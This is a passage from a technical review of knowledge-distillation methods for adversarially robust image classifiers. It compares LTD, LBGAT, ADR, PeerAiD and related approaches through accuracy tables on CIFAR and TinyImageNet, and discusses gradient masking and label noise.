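The CIFAR-100 result is better, with gains of almost four points in clean accuracy and more than two in robustness. Wu, Wang and Chen list slightly lower figures for LTD, 64.07% clean and 30.59% robust accuracy. In their own experiments, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AWP and weight averaging but no teacher reached 63.11% and 30.73%. Compared with that baseline, LTD is about a point better in clean accuracy and has little or no advantage in robustness.

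LTD compares better at a smaller λ. With AWP and λ = 3, the student had 87.66% clean and 56.39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 66.67% and 30.63% on CIFAR-100. The network with AWP and weight averaging had 87.42% and 55.01% on CIFAR-10. The LTD student was therefore 1.4 points more robust on CIFAR-10, and it was 3.6 points more accurate on clean images on CIFAR-100, without a significant loss in the other measure on either dataset. Different groups trained these networks, so the comparison is still imperfect.

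On ImageNet, the ResNet-50 student gained 1.9 points of robustness and lost 1.6 points of clean accuracy, which may be just the usual trade-off between the two. The WideResNet-50-2 student gained 3.9 points and lost only 0.4. Its robustness gain is LTD's largest, which fits the argument that soft labels matter most where images are ambiguous. But Chen and Lee did not train either network without a teacher under their own recipe, so the size of the teacher's effect is uncertain.

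They also tried an adversarially trained teacher in LTD, but the CIFAR-10 student's clean accuracy fell below 82%.

### Whether LTD masks gradients

LTD keeps the student at temperature 1 throughout, so it avoids the temperature change that masked the gradients in defensive distillation. The accuracies above also come from AutoAttack, which is good evidence against gradient masking, though Chen and Lee did not design an attack specifically for LTD.

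The safeguard failed at temperatures of 15 and 20. The student resisted nearly all attacks during training, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to zero. It had effectively become a conventionally trained network, with a typical clean accuracy of more than 94%.

One likely reason is that a very soft target weakens the robustness term. If a student outputs (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on the clean image and an attack swaps the first two probabilities, the KL divergence is about 2.5. If the clean output is (0.38, 0.31, 0.31), the same swap still changes the predicted class, but the divergence is only about 0.014. Training therefore barely penalizes a student with nearly flat outputs when an attack changes its prediction. This would explain why the student was fragile, but not why PGD failed to reveal it.

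The temperature search doesn't protect against this problem. Temperatures of 15 and 20 were both within the range that the first stage allowed, and the second stage searches for a low loss, which a network can also achieve if the training attacks fail. Anyone using LTD should therefore test each candidate temperature with AutoAttack.

### Matching the teacher's logits

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, match logits instead of probabilities. Their basic method, BGAT, minimises the squared difference between the student's logits on the attacked image and a clean-trained teacher's logits on the original:

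$$\big\|Z_{\text{student}}(x')-Z_{\text{teacher}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The student never trains directly on the true label. Cui and colleagues argue that the teacher prevents absurd mistakes. An ordinary network may mistake a dog for a cat, but an adversarially trained one may confidently call the dog a truck, because attackers can push an image toward any class.

The main version, LBGAT, trains both networks together from random weights. The clean network's loss adds cross-entropy on the true label to the squared difference, so it is trained to classify clean images well while keeping its outputs close to the robust network's. After training, only the robust network is needed.

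The teacher and student differ in size in both versions. The student is a WideResNet-34-10, and BGAT's teacher is an ensemble of two large networks. LBGAT's clean network is a ResNet-18 with about a quarter of the student's parameters, so its results show whether a teacher *no larger* than its student can help. These are the results under AutoAttack, where α is the weight of a TRADES penalty.

| WideResNet-34-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
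|---|---|---|
| TRADES, α = 1 | 88.64% / 48.11% | 62.37% / 22.24% |
| TRADES, α = 6 | 84.92% / 52.64% | 56.50% / 26.87% |
| LBGAT, α = 0 | 88.22% / 52.86% | 70.03% / 27.05% |
| LBGAT, α = 6 | 81.98% / 53.14% | 60.43% / 29.34% |

On CIFAR-10, LBGAT with α = 0 is 4.8 points more robust than TRADES with α = 1, at nearly the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it beats TRADES with α = 6 by 13.5 points of clean accuracy and matches its robustness.

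Weaker attacks made LBGAT look more robust than it is. On CIFAR-100 under 20-step PGD, its lead in robustness over TRADES (α = 6) was 2.1 points when LBGAT used α = 0 and 4.6 points when it used α = 6. Under AutoAttack, the leads were 0.2 and 2.5 points.

Adding the true label to the student's loss cut its robust accuracy under PGD from 57.55% to 55.50% on CIFAR-10 and barely changed its clean accuracy. Replacing the squared difference with KL divergence cut robust accuracy to 56.10%. Cui and colleagues also tried sharing the convolutional layers between the two networks to save computation, but robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack fell by two to three points.

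### Helper examples

Rahul Rade and Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli introduced helper-based adversarial training, which takes much less information from the clean-trained network. They argue that adversarial training pushes decision boundaries too far from the training images in the directions that attackers use, which reduces clean accuracy because some inputs from one class are then classified as another.

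As *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) describes it, the method adds a third term to TRADES. It takes the attacked image *x′* and doubles the perturbation:

$$x_{\text{helper}}=x+2(x'-x)$$

If the limit is 8/255, a pixel in the helper image can change by up to 16/255. The clean-trained network labels this image, usually with the wrong class that the attack was pushing toward. The student learns to keep its original answer at *x′* but to change it once the perturbation is doubled, which limits how far the boundary can move. The clean-trained network gives the student only a class label, so the two networks need not be the same size.

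The gains are mainly in clean accuracy. Wu, Wang and Chen report that a helper-trained ResNet-18 reached 52.60% clean and 18.14% robust accuracy on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, compared with 45.87% and 18.06% for plain adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, with images from a generative model, a similar network reached 61.50% and 28.88%, compared with 56.87% and 28.50% for Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) also found excessive margins in adversarially trained networks and used a teacher to reduce them.

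### Starting from the teacher's weights

Research on clean-trained teachers had produced contradictory results, and Zhou and Pei (2025) suspected that the student's size was the reason. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, they ran five distillation methods on CIFAR-10 with clean-trained teachers and two network sizes. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

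| Method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 83.92% / 51.71% | 86.84% / 56.83% |
| ARD | 80.11% / 48.60% | 88.84% / 58.22% |
| IAD | 79.82% / 49.71% | 87.65% / 60.65% |
| RSLAD | 86.93% / 46.00% | 87.91% / 60.46% |
| LTD | 80.85% / 50.80% | 84.42% / 58.80% |
| LBGAT | 77.85% / 45.80% | 88.70% / 59.64% |

All five methods made the larger network more robust and the smaller one less robust. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern, except for LTD on the larger network and RSLAD on the smaller one. Zhou and Pei conclude that a clean-trained teacher's outputs are good training targets but are hard for a small robust network to match.

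Their own method, CKTAT, makes the task easier in two ways. It softens the teacher's output with a temperature of 5, and it starts the student from the teacher's weights, which requires the two networks to have the same architecture. The loss is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}(x),\,q(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x),\,q(x')\big)$$

This differs from LTD in that the student matches the teacher on the attacked image as well as through its own clean output.

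In Zhou and Pei's CIFAR-10 comparison, a student with β = 6 had 83.45% clean accuracy and 51.87% accuracy under AutoAttack. With β = 0, it had 86.54% and 50.01%. The plain adversarially trained network had only 43.77% robust accuracy, which suggests that it had overfitted. A better baseline is the best TRADES checkpoint from Wu, Wang and Chen's ResNet-18 experiments, which had 82.95% and 50.10%. (The comparison does not name the network, but its baseline matches Zhou and Pei's ResNet-18.) The student with β = 0 is about as robust as the TRADES checkpoint and has 3.6 points more clean accuracy.

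Removing the teacher's term from CKTAT lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.5 points. Starting the student from random weights instead of the teacher's weights lowered each by about one point. The benefit of starting from the teacher's weights may not carry over to other methods, since robust accuracy fell from 50.38% to 49.45% when Wu, Wang and Chen started their own method from a clean-trained network.

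Zhou and Pei explain the benefit with a simplified dataset in which each class has two features. Of the images in a class, 60% show both features, 20% show only the first and 20% show only the second. In ordinary training, a network that has learned the first feature only benefits from learning the second. In adversarial training, however, the second feature is fragile at first, so it gives the attacker another way to cause errors on images that show both.

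In Zhou and Pei's example, with a small arithmetic error corrected, learning the second feature raises the correct class's probability from 0 to 0.20 on attacked images that show only that feature. But on the larger group that shows both features, the probability falls from 0.52 to 0.21. The average robust error rises, so adversarial training does not reward learning the second feature. A teacher trained on clean images has already learned both and can pass them on. The calculation shows only that this can happen, because Zhou and Pei set the fragility of each feature by hand.

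### A clean teacher alongside a robust one

A student can also have two teachers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. Takahashi and colleagues extended information bottleneck distillation, in which a student matches a robust teacher's soft labels and internal features. An attention module, a learned table of weights, determines which of the teacher's layers guide which of the student's.

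Two methods add a teacher trained only on clean images alongside the robust teacher. In double distillation, the student matches the clean teacher's output on clean images and the robust teacher's output on attacked ones, but takes internal features only from the robust teacher. In joint distillation, the student takes features from both teachers. The loss on attacked images has nine times the weight of the loss on clean ones.

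On CIFAR-10, both teachers are WideResNet-34-10s, which are larger than the standard student, a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters. Takahashi and colleagues also tried students of other sizes, again reporting the AutoAttack result as the second figure.

| Student's parameters | Robust teacher only | Joint distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% / 44.29% | 79.56% / 43.55% |
| 5 million | 81.91% / 48.82% | 82.07% / 48.11% |
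| 11 million | 83.62% / 51.78% | 84.02% / 51.89% |
| 21 million | 83.93% / 53.52% | 85.08% / 53.36% |

The standard student's gain is so small that it could be due to chance. The largest student gained more than a point of clean accuracy with almost no change in robustness, while the two smallest lost about 0.7 points of robustness. This agrees with Zhou and Pei's finding that larger students benefit more from clean-trained teachers. An equal-size student might gain even more, but the largest student tested had less than half as many parameters as its teachers.

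On CIFAR-100, joint distillation raised clean accuracy from 58.28% to 59.45% and lowered robust accuracy from 29.04% to 28.79%. Training took about 1.5 times as long as with one teacher.

Giving the clean teacher more influence can lower the student's robust accuracy. B-MTARD, an earlier method, balances two teachers by adjusting their weights and temperatures during training. In the same CIFAR-10 comparison, its student had 89.52% clean accuracy but 45.12% robust accuracy. When Takahashi and colleagues added this balancing to joint distillation, clean accuracy rose to 86.77% and robust accuracy fell to 47.14%.

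### Are clean-trained teachers too confident?

Wu, Wang and Chen object to using clean-trained networks to guide students on clean images. In their comparison of ResNet-18s, the clean-trained network was confident on both clean and attacked images, though its output often changed completely under attack. The robust network was much less confident on both, and its output changed little even when an attack succeeded. A student that copies the clean-trained network's confidence on clean images therefore copies a level of confidence that robust networks do not have.

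The objection applies even more strongly to ordinary adversarial training, because a one-hot label is more confident than any teacher. Wu, Wang and Chen criticise one-hot labels for the same reason. A confident teacher could therefore still be better than the true label, but worse than a less confident teacher.

The temperature experiments partly support them. Without softening, the CKTAT student had 81.64% clean accuracy and 53.40% accuracy under PGD, both lower than the version without the teacher's term. The teacher helped at a temperature of 5, so its confidence was a problem for this student that softening fixed.

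The WideResNet-34-10 results fit the objection less well. LTD's student improved on the published TRADES network even at temperature 1, and LBGAT, which matches unsoftened logits, has the largest gain in clean accuracy of any method here. LBGAT's clean network may become less confident as it trains alongside the student, but Cui and colleagues did not measure this. A large student may also have enough capacity to be both confident and robust. With a clean-trained teacher, AKD's smaller ResNet-18 also gained on both measures on CIFAR-100, although its baseline there was weak.

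Helper-based training avoids the problem altogether, because the student never sees how confident the clean-trained network is.

Wu, Wang and Chen instead take soft labels from a model whose weights are a running average of the student's. They compared this method with LTD and LBGAT on CIFAR-100, using published figures for the other two. All three methods used a WideResNet-34-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
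|---|---|---|
| LTD | 64.07% | 30.59% |
| LBGAT | 62.99% | 31.20% |
| Soft labels from the student's averaged weights | 62.21% | 31.60% |

The network trained on labels from the less confident source was the most robust, by 0.4 points over LBGAT and one point over LTD, but it had the lowest clean accuracy. It also used AWP and weight averaging, so the labels may not account for all of its lead in robustness.

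## Earlier checkpoints, averaged weights and peers as teachers

Several methods that take soft labels from a network of the student's own size also average the student's weights. Weight averaging makes a network more robust even without a teacher, so a fair test compares the student with a network trained on one-hot labels with weight averaging.

### A copy trained in advance

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined distillation with weight averaging to stop robust overfitting. Their ResNet-18 student learns from two ResNet-18 teachers, one trained on clean images and one trained adversarially, each taken from its best checkpoint. AI-Scholar's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression* describes the loss as a weighted sum of the ordinary adversarial training loss and one distillation term for each teacher.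 Averaging of the student's weights starts when the learning rate is first cut.

Chen and colleagues report that combining the teachers with weight averaging raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points. These ranges don't separate the effect of the teachers from the effect of averaging. In *PeerAiD*, Jung, Jang and colleagues (2024) reran the method on TinyImageNet with a ResNet-18 and also tested weight averaging alone.

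| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 46.25% | 17.80% |
| With weight averaging | 49.10% | 19.46% |
| With weight averaging and two teachers | 50.47% | 20.01% |

Averaging accounts for three-quarters of the gain in robustness and two-thirds of the gain in clean accuracy. The teachers add 0.55 points of robustness and 1.4 points of clean accuracy.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-18, without weight averaging, to teach a student with the same architecture. As in AKD, the student's target mixed the teacher's output on the attacked image with the true label. Dong and colleagues tried the temperature of 2 and teacher weight of 0.5 that Chen and colleagues had suggested, then values selected automatically using attacked validation images. On both CIFAR datasets, the automatic method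 gave a temperature of about 1.5 and a teacher weight of about 0.8, close to the weights that had worked best for AKD. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, then at the last.

| Dataset | No teacher | Suggested settings | Automatic settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.35% / 41.42% | 48.76% / 46.33% | 49.05% / 48.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.79% / 19.75% | 25.77% / 23.58% | 26.36% / 26.24% |
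| TinyImageNet | 17.20% / 15.40% | 17.86% / 17.18% | 18.29% / 18.39% |

With the automatic settings, the CIFAR-10 student ended training 7.4 points ahead of the network without a teacher. At the best checkpoints, it was only 1.7 points ahead, because early stopping also avoids most of the overfitting and requires no extra training. The best-checkpoint gains on the other two datasets were 1.6 and 1.1 points. Clean accuracy rose by about 1.5 points on the CIFAR datasets and fell slightly on TinyImageNet.

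On TinyImageNet, the suggested settings raised robustness by 0.66 points at the best checkpoint, close to the 0.55 points in Jung and colleagues' test. The two experiments used different recipes and numbers of teachers, but in both, the copy seems to contribute less than weight averaging.

### The running average as a teacher

Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification (ADR), the method of Wu, Wang and Chen, removes the need to train a teacher first. The teacher's weights θₜ are a running average of the student's weights θₛ, updated after every training step:

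$$\theta_t \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_t+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_s,\qquad \gamma=0.995$$

With batches of 128 images, one pass through the 50,000 CIFAR training images takes 391 steps, so about 86% of the average comes from the latest pass. The teacher is nearly the same network as the student, with the fluctuations between steps smoothed out.

For each image, ADR computes the teacher's probabilities *p* from the clean version at temperature τ and mixes them with the true label *y*:

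$$\text{target}=\lambda_x\,p+(1-\lambda_x)\,y,\qquad \lambda_x=\lambda-\big(\max_i p_i-p_y\big)$$

$p_y$ is the probability of the true class. If the teacher predicts the true class, the bracket is zero and the teacher's output gets the full weight λ. Otherwise, the weight falls by the gap between the probabilities of the class it predicts and the true class, but not below zero. The target replaces the one-hot label in both the attack and the training loss.

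The schedule raises λ from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR and from 0.5 to 0.9 on TinyImageNet, because the averaged network becomes more accurate as training goes on. Meanwhile, the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10, from 1.5 to 1 on CIFAR-100 and from 2 to 1.5 on TinyImageNet. Wu, Wang and Chen say that the high initial temperature makes the first labels almost uniform. But a temperature of 1.5 or 2.5 is too low to do that alone, so the main reason is probably that a barely trained network gives every class a similar logit.

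Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the averaged network gives the image logits of 2, 3 and 0 near the end of training on CIFAR-10. The label is then calculated as follows:

1. Dividing by τ = 2 gives 1, 1.5 and 0, and the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.33, 0.55 and 0.12.
2. The teacher favours the second class by 0.55 − 0.33 = 0.22, so its weight falls from 0.95 to 0.73.
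3. The target is 0.73 times the teacher's probabilities plus 0.27 for the true class, which gives (0.51, 0.40, 0.09).

Without the correction, the target would have been (0.36, 0.52, 0.12), which gives the wrong class the highest probability. At the start of training, when τ is 2.5 and λ is 0.7, the same logits would give (0.65, 0.27, 0.08), which is closer to the true label.

The correction always leaves the true class with the highest target. If the teacher gives a wrong class a probability *g* higher than the true class's, and the teacher's weight stays above zero, the true class's target is still higher than the wrong class's by (1 − λ)(1 + *g*) + *g*², which is positive whenever λ is below 1. AKD's fixed weight does not guarantee this.

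### ADR's results

These are Wu, Wang and Chen's results for a ResNet-18 without weight averaging at test time. The first two columns of figures give clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of training, first without ADR and then with it.

| Dataset and base method | Without ADR | With ADR | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
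| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 82.52% / 48.81% | 82.41% / 50.38% | 43.19% → 47.18% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 82.95% / 50.10% | 83.40% / 51.02% | 48.17% → 50.40% |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial training | 55.81% / 24.95% | 56.10% / 26.87% | 19.66% → 24.23% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 56.37% / 24.71% | 56.54% / 26.42% | 23.78% → 25.15% |
| TinyImageNet, adversarial training | 45.87% / 18.06% | 48.19% / 19.46% | 15.86% → 18.83% |
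| TinyImageNet, TRADES | 48.49% / 17.35% | 51.82% / 19.17% | 16.40% → 18.86% |

ADR raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint. It barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR and raised it by two to three points on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR-10 gain is much larger than the variation between runs. Over five repetitions, robust accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 54.91% with ADR and 52.60% without it, with standard deviations below 0.2 points.

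ADR's gains over adversarial training are about as large as those from Dong and colleagues' separately trained teacher with automatic settings. ADR needs only one extra forward pass per step, which lengthened training by about 2% for a ResNet-18 and 4% for a WideResNet-34-10. However, the separate teacher prevented overfitting better on CIFAR-10, where its student lost 0.25 points between the best and last checkpoints, compared with 3.2 for the ADR student.

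Wu, Wang and Chen also claim that ADR outperforms distillation from a separate teacher. They report 28.50% robust accuracy for ADR on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.70% for RSLAD, 25.84% for IAD and 25.65% for ARD. But the 28.50% result combined ADR with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation. ADR alone reached 26.87%, almost the same as RSLAD.

*Soften to Defend* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method in which the network refines its own training labels to avoid memorising noisy ones.

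### What ADR adds to weight averaging and AWP

ADR maintains an averaged network, which one can deploy directly instead of using as a teacher. For a ResNet-18, the two uses give similar robustness. On CIFAR-10, weight averaging with one-hot labels reached 49.93%, and ADR without averaging at test time reached 50.38%. For a WideResNet-34-10, deploying the averaged network was better by 0.7 to 0.9 points on all three datasets.

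Dongxian Wu, Shu-Tao Xia and Yisen Wang introduced adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) in 2020. Before each update, AWP moves the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked images. It computes the gradient at that worse point and applies the update to the original weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\rho\|\theta_l\|}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta+v,\,x',\,y)\big]$$

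Here $v_l$ is the change to the weights $\theta_l$ of layer *l*. With ρ = 0.005, the value Wu, Wang and Chen used, each layer can move by at most 0.5% of the length of its weight vector. Training then favours weights whose loss stays low under small changes. AWP lengthened training by about 13%.

In the next table, WA stands for weight averaging, and each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack.

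| Network and dataset | WA | WA + ADR | WA + AWP | WA + AWP + ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 83.71% / 49.93% | 82.89% / 50.85% | 82.91% / 50.72% | 83.26% / 51.18% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 53.54% / 26.27% | 58.30% / 27.51% | 59.06% / 27.36% | 57.36% / 28.50% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 49.10% / 19.30% | 48.55% / 20.23% | 48.61% / 19.58% | 48.27% / 20.12% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 83.48% / 53.97% | 82.93% / 54.10% | 87.42% / 55.01% | 86.11% / 55.26% |
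| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 60.04% / 30.22% | 57.42% / 30.46% | 63.11% / 30.73% | 62.21% / 31.60% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TinyImageNet | 53.21% / 22.77% | 51.03% / 23.01% | 53.35% / 23.22% | 51.44% / 23.33% |

ADR is still worth using on the ResNet-18. It improved robustness by about a point over weight averaging alone, and by half a point to a point when the network was also trained with AWP, although in that case it lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.7 points.

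For the WideResNet-34-10 trained with both other methods, ADR lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points on every dataset. The robustness gains of 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.11 on TinyImageNet could be chance. The 0.87-point gain on CIFAR-100 is probably real, but it is only about as large as the loss in clean accuracy. Wu, Wang and Chen reused the temperature and label weights from the ResNet-18 and suggest that tuning them for the larger network might avoid some of the loss.

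They compared ADR with one-hot labels across a range of TRADES weights, and ADR gave the better trade-off. This supports ADR as a replacement for one-hot labels, but it doesn't show whether ADR improves on AWP at equal clean accuracy. Their CIFAR-100 comparison also includes a WideResNet-34-10 that Sravanti Addepalli and colleagues trained with stronger image augmentation. Its clean accuracy was 68.74%, 6.5 points higher than the full ADR network's, and its robust accuracy was 31.30%, 0.3 points lower.

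### How much the methods overlap

ADR improves robustness less when combined with weight averaging and AWP, which suggests that its effect partly overlaps with theirs. On CIFAR-10, it added 1.13 points of robustness to a plain adversarially trained WideResNet-34-10, but only 0.25 to one that used both other methods. The gain fell from 1.09 points to 0.11 on TinyImageNet, but only from 0.90 to 0.87 on CIFAR-100. For the ResNet-18, the gain shrank by between 40% and 70%, again with the smallest reduction on CIFAR-100.

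The overlap probably arises because all three methods make the loss flatter, so it rises less when the weights change slightly. Earlier research linked flatness to a smaller gap between robust accuracy on training and test data. AWP optimizes for flatness directly, averaging tends to produce it, and Wu, Wang and Chen observed it in ADR networks when they moved the weights in a random direction. Some of ADR's flatness may come from lower confidence, though, because shrinking a network's logits also makes its loss change more slowly.

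TRADES overlaps with ADR too, since it already trains the network on its own soft output. Adding ADR to a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, weight averaging and AWP reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.25% to 50.59% and clean accuracy from 81.48% to 80.84%. On TinyImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 17.66% to 19.48% and clean accuracy from 49.21% to 51.38%. The TRADES baseline there was weak, but the network trained with ADR still had 2.8 points more clean accuracy than one trained with ordinary adversarial training, weight averaging and AWP, at about the same robustness.

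### A peer that defends only against attacks on the student

Zhu and colleagues found that a fixed teacher misclassifies more and more of the images made by attacking the student. A robust teacher is trained on attacks against itself, which differ from attacks on another network. PeerAiD, the method of Jung and colleagues, therefore trains a second network, the peer, from scratch alongside the student, and trains both on images made by attacking the student.

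The attack looks for the *x′* that maximises KL(*p*(*x*) ‖ *q*(*x′*)), where *p* is now the peer's output and *q* the student's. The two networks then minimise these losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{peer}}=\gamma_1 H\big(y,p(x')\big)+\gamma_2\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(\tau)}(x')\,\|\,p^{(\tau)}(x')\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}}=\lambda_1 H\big(y,q(x')\big)+\lambda_2\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}(x')\,\|\,q^{(\tau)}(x')\big)+\lambda_3\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q^{(\tau)}(x)\,\|\,q^{(\tau)}(x')\big)$$

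Each network learns from the true label and from the other network. The last loss term for the student is a TRADES-style penalty for changing its output under attack.

Jung and colleagues compared three ResNet-18 teachers on CIFAR-100, each guiding another ResNet-18. Robust accuracy here is under 20-step PGD.

| Teacher | Clean accuracy | Under attacks on the teacher | Under attacks on the student | Student's robust accuracy |
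|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 75.63% | 0.00% | 69.19% | 29.69% |
| Pretrained, robust | 57.30% | 24.15% | 39.46% | 24.48% |
| Pretrained, clean images | 75.48% | 0.00% | 43.05% | 14.39% |

The peer has no robustness of its own and is as accurate on clean images as a conventionally trained network. The attacks follow the student's gradients, not the peer's, so the peer can learn the altered images without giving up clean accuracy. If the attacks targeted the peer, it would have to become robust and would lose the accuracy that makes its outputs useful.

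The student's advantage is probably smaller than this table suggests. In the same paper, a ResNet-18 trained with RSLAD and a fixed robust teacher of its own size reached 30.78% under this attack, more than the PeerAiD student. Under AutoAttack, the PeerAiD student did better, with 27.33% compared to 25.96% for RSLAD.

It is also unclear how much the student learns from the peer's soft labels. The supplement to *PeerAiD* gives λ₂ as 0 on both CIFAR datasets, which would mean the peer influences the student there only through the attack. On TinyImageNet, λ₂ is 0.035 and λ₁ is 35. But the CIFAR-10 training command in the *PeerAiD* code sets the first weight to 0 and the second to 1. Either the code numbers the terms differently or one of the two sources is wrong, so anyone reproducing the method should check which term each weight multiplies.

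### PeerAiD's results at equal size

The teachers in this table have the same architecture as their students. Jung and colleagues ran both distillation methods with weight averaging. The networks without a teacher come from Wu, Wang and Chen and were trained with weight averaging and AWP.

| Network and dataset | No teacher | Chen and colleagues' method | PeerAiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.91% / 50.72% | 83.99% / 50.12% | 85.01% / 52.57% |
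| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 59.06% / 27.36% | 58.84% / 25.83% | 59.35% / 27.33% |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 48.61% / 19.58% | 50.47% / 20.01% | 55.19% / 21.67% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.42% / 55.01% | 87.83% / 54.25% | 85.64% / 55.21% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 63.11% / 30.73% | 61.83% / 28.88% | 61.33% / 30.06% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TinyImageNet | 53.35% / 23.22% | 54.82% / 24.09% | 58.07% / 24.82% |

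PeerAiD is better on both measures for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for both networks on TinyImageNet, where its clean accuracy is five to seven points higher. It roughly ties for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For the WideResNet-34-10, its clean accuracy is 1.8 points lower and its robustness 0.2 points higher on CIFAR-10, and it is worse on both measures on CIFAR-100.

Longer training may explain part of PeerAiD's lead, since its ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on TinyImageNet and the network without a teacher trained for 80. PeerAiD also trains two networks at once. Weight averaging does not explain the lead, because without it the PeerAiD student on TinyImageNet still had 54.01% clean and 20.00% robust accuracy, compared with 46.25% and 17.80% for plain adversarial training in the same study.

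Jung and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking. Increasing PGD from 10 steps to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 only from 55.54% to 53.94%, and an attack without a perturbation limit reduced it to zero.

A larger peer didn't help on CIFAR-100. When a WideResNet-34-10, which has four times as many parameters, replaced the ResNet-18 peer, the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy fell from 27.33% to 26.99% and its clean accuracy from 59.35% to 57.63%. The five other methods in the comparison also produced slightly less robust students with the larger network.

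### Teachers that the student helps to train

More recent methods also change the teacher, though mainly to improve smaller students. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) trains one large network that contains many smaller ones. The full network is the teacher and the smaller ones are students that share its weights, so each update to a student also changes the teacher. ProARD uses RSLAD's loss and reduces the students' size in stages, because picking sizes at random from the start gave much worse students.

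*CARD* (2026) first distils the teacher into a compact student. It then freezes the student, uses the student's outputs to refine the teacher, and distils the refined teacher into the student again. Freezing the student gives the teacher stable feedback, whereas in PeerAiD both networks change at every step.

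## Why soft targets help and when a robust teacher does harm

A same-size teacher usually improves the student's last checkpoint much more than its best one, which suggests that distillation helps mainly by reducing robust overfitting. Soft labels seem to limit this overfitting by making the student less likely to memorise images that it can't classify robustly. A teacher that is very confident about those images removes this benefit, even if the teacher is highly robust.

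### Labels that no longer fit the image

Adversarial training changes an image but keeps its label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* argues that this makes some labels wrong. Suppose an attack makes a picture of a cat slightly more dog-like, so that the true probability of "cat" falls from 100% to 90%. If attacks do this to every training image and the labels stay the same, the training set is equivalent to one with 10% wrong labels. Late in training, the network memorises these errors and its robust test accuracy falls.

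Dong and colleagues support this with a theorem about attacks computed from the true class probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong labels is at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)\,s_{\min}}{2L}-\frac{s_{\max}\,\varepsilon^{2}}{4}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here *q* is the average true probability of the assigned label before the attack, *N* is the number of images, *L* limits how fast the true probabilities can change with the input, and $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest curvatures of those probabilities. For small perturbation limits, the bound rises with ε and with the ambiguity of the images. If every image is unambiguous, *q* is 1 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The cat example starts from such an image and assumes that the attack changes its true probabilities.

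The experiments are better evidence, and their results fit the theorem. Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then used standard training on the fixed, altered images. The network clearly overfitted when the perturbation limit was 16/255. Networks trained on the original images, or on images with random noise of up to 80/255, did not overfit. In adversarial training, overfitting also disappeared when the perturbation limit was small or when the training set contained only images that an ensemble classified with high confidence.

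Memorising wrong labels harms robustness more than ordinary accuracy. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), networks fitted deliberately wrong labels. As the share of these labels rose, the networks' error under PGD attack jumped, while their ordinary test error grew much more slowly.

If the labels are wrong in this way, a teacher helps when its output is closer than a one-hot label to the attacked image's true probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A one-hot label puts 0.3 of the probability on the wrong class. If the teacher ranks the right class first, there is a temperature at which it gives that class exactly 0.7. It can then misplace at most the remaining 0.3, however it divides that amount between the other classes. If the teacher ranks a wrong class first, mixing in some of the one-hot label brings the target closer to the true probabilities,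 provided the labelled class still has a true probability of at least one half.

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, so Dong and colleagues use one temperature and one label weight for the whole dataset. They tested this choice on blended pairs of photographs, for which they could set the true probabilities, and found that the best temperature for most individual images was between 0.5 and 1.5. A single setting is therefore reasonable, but it can't correct the teacher's errors on particular images, and they leave that problem open.

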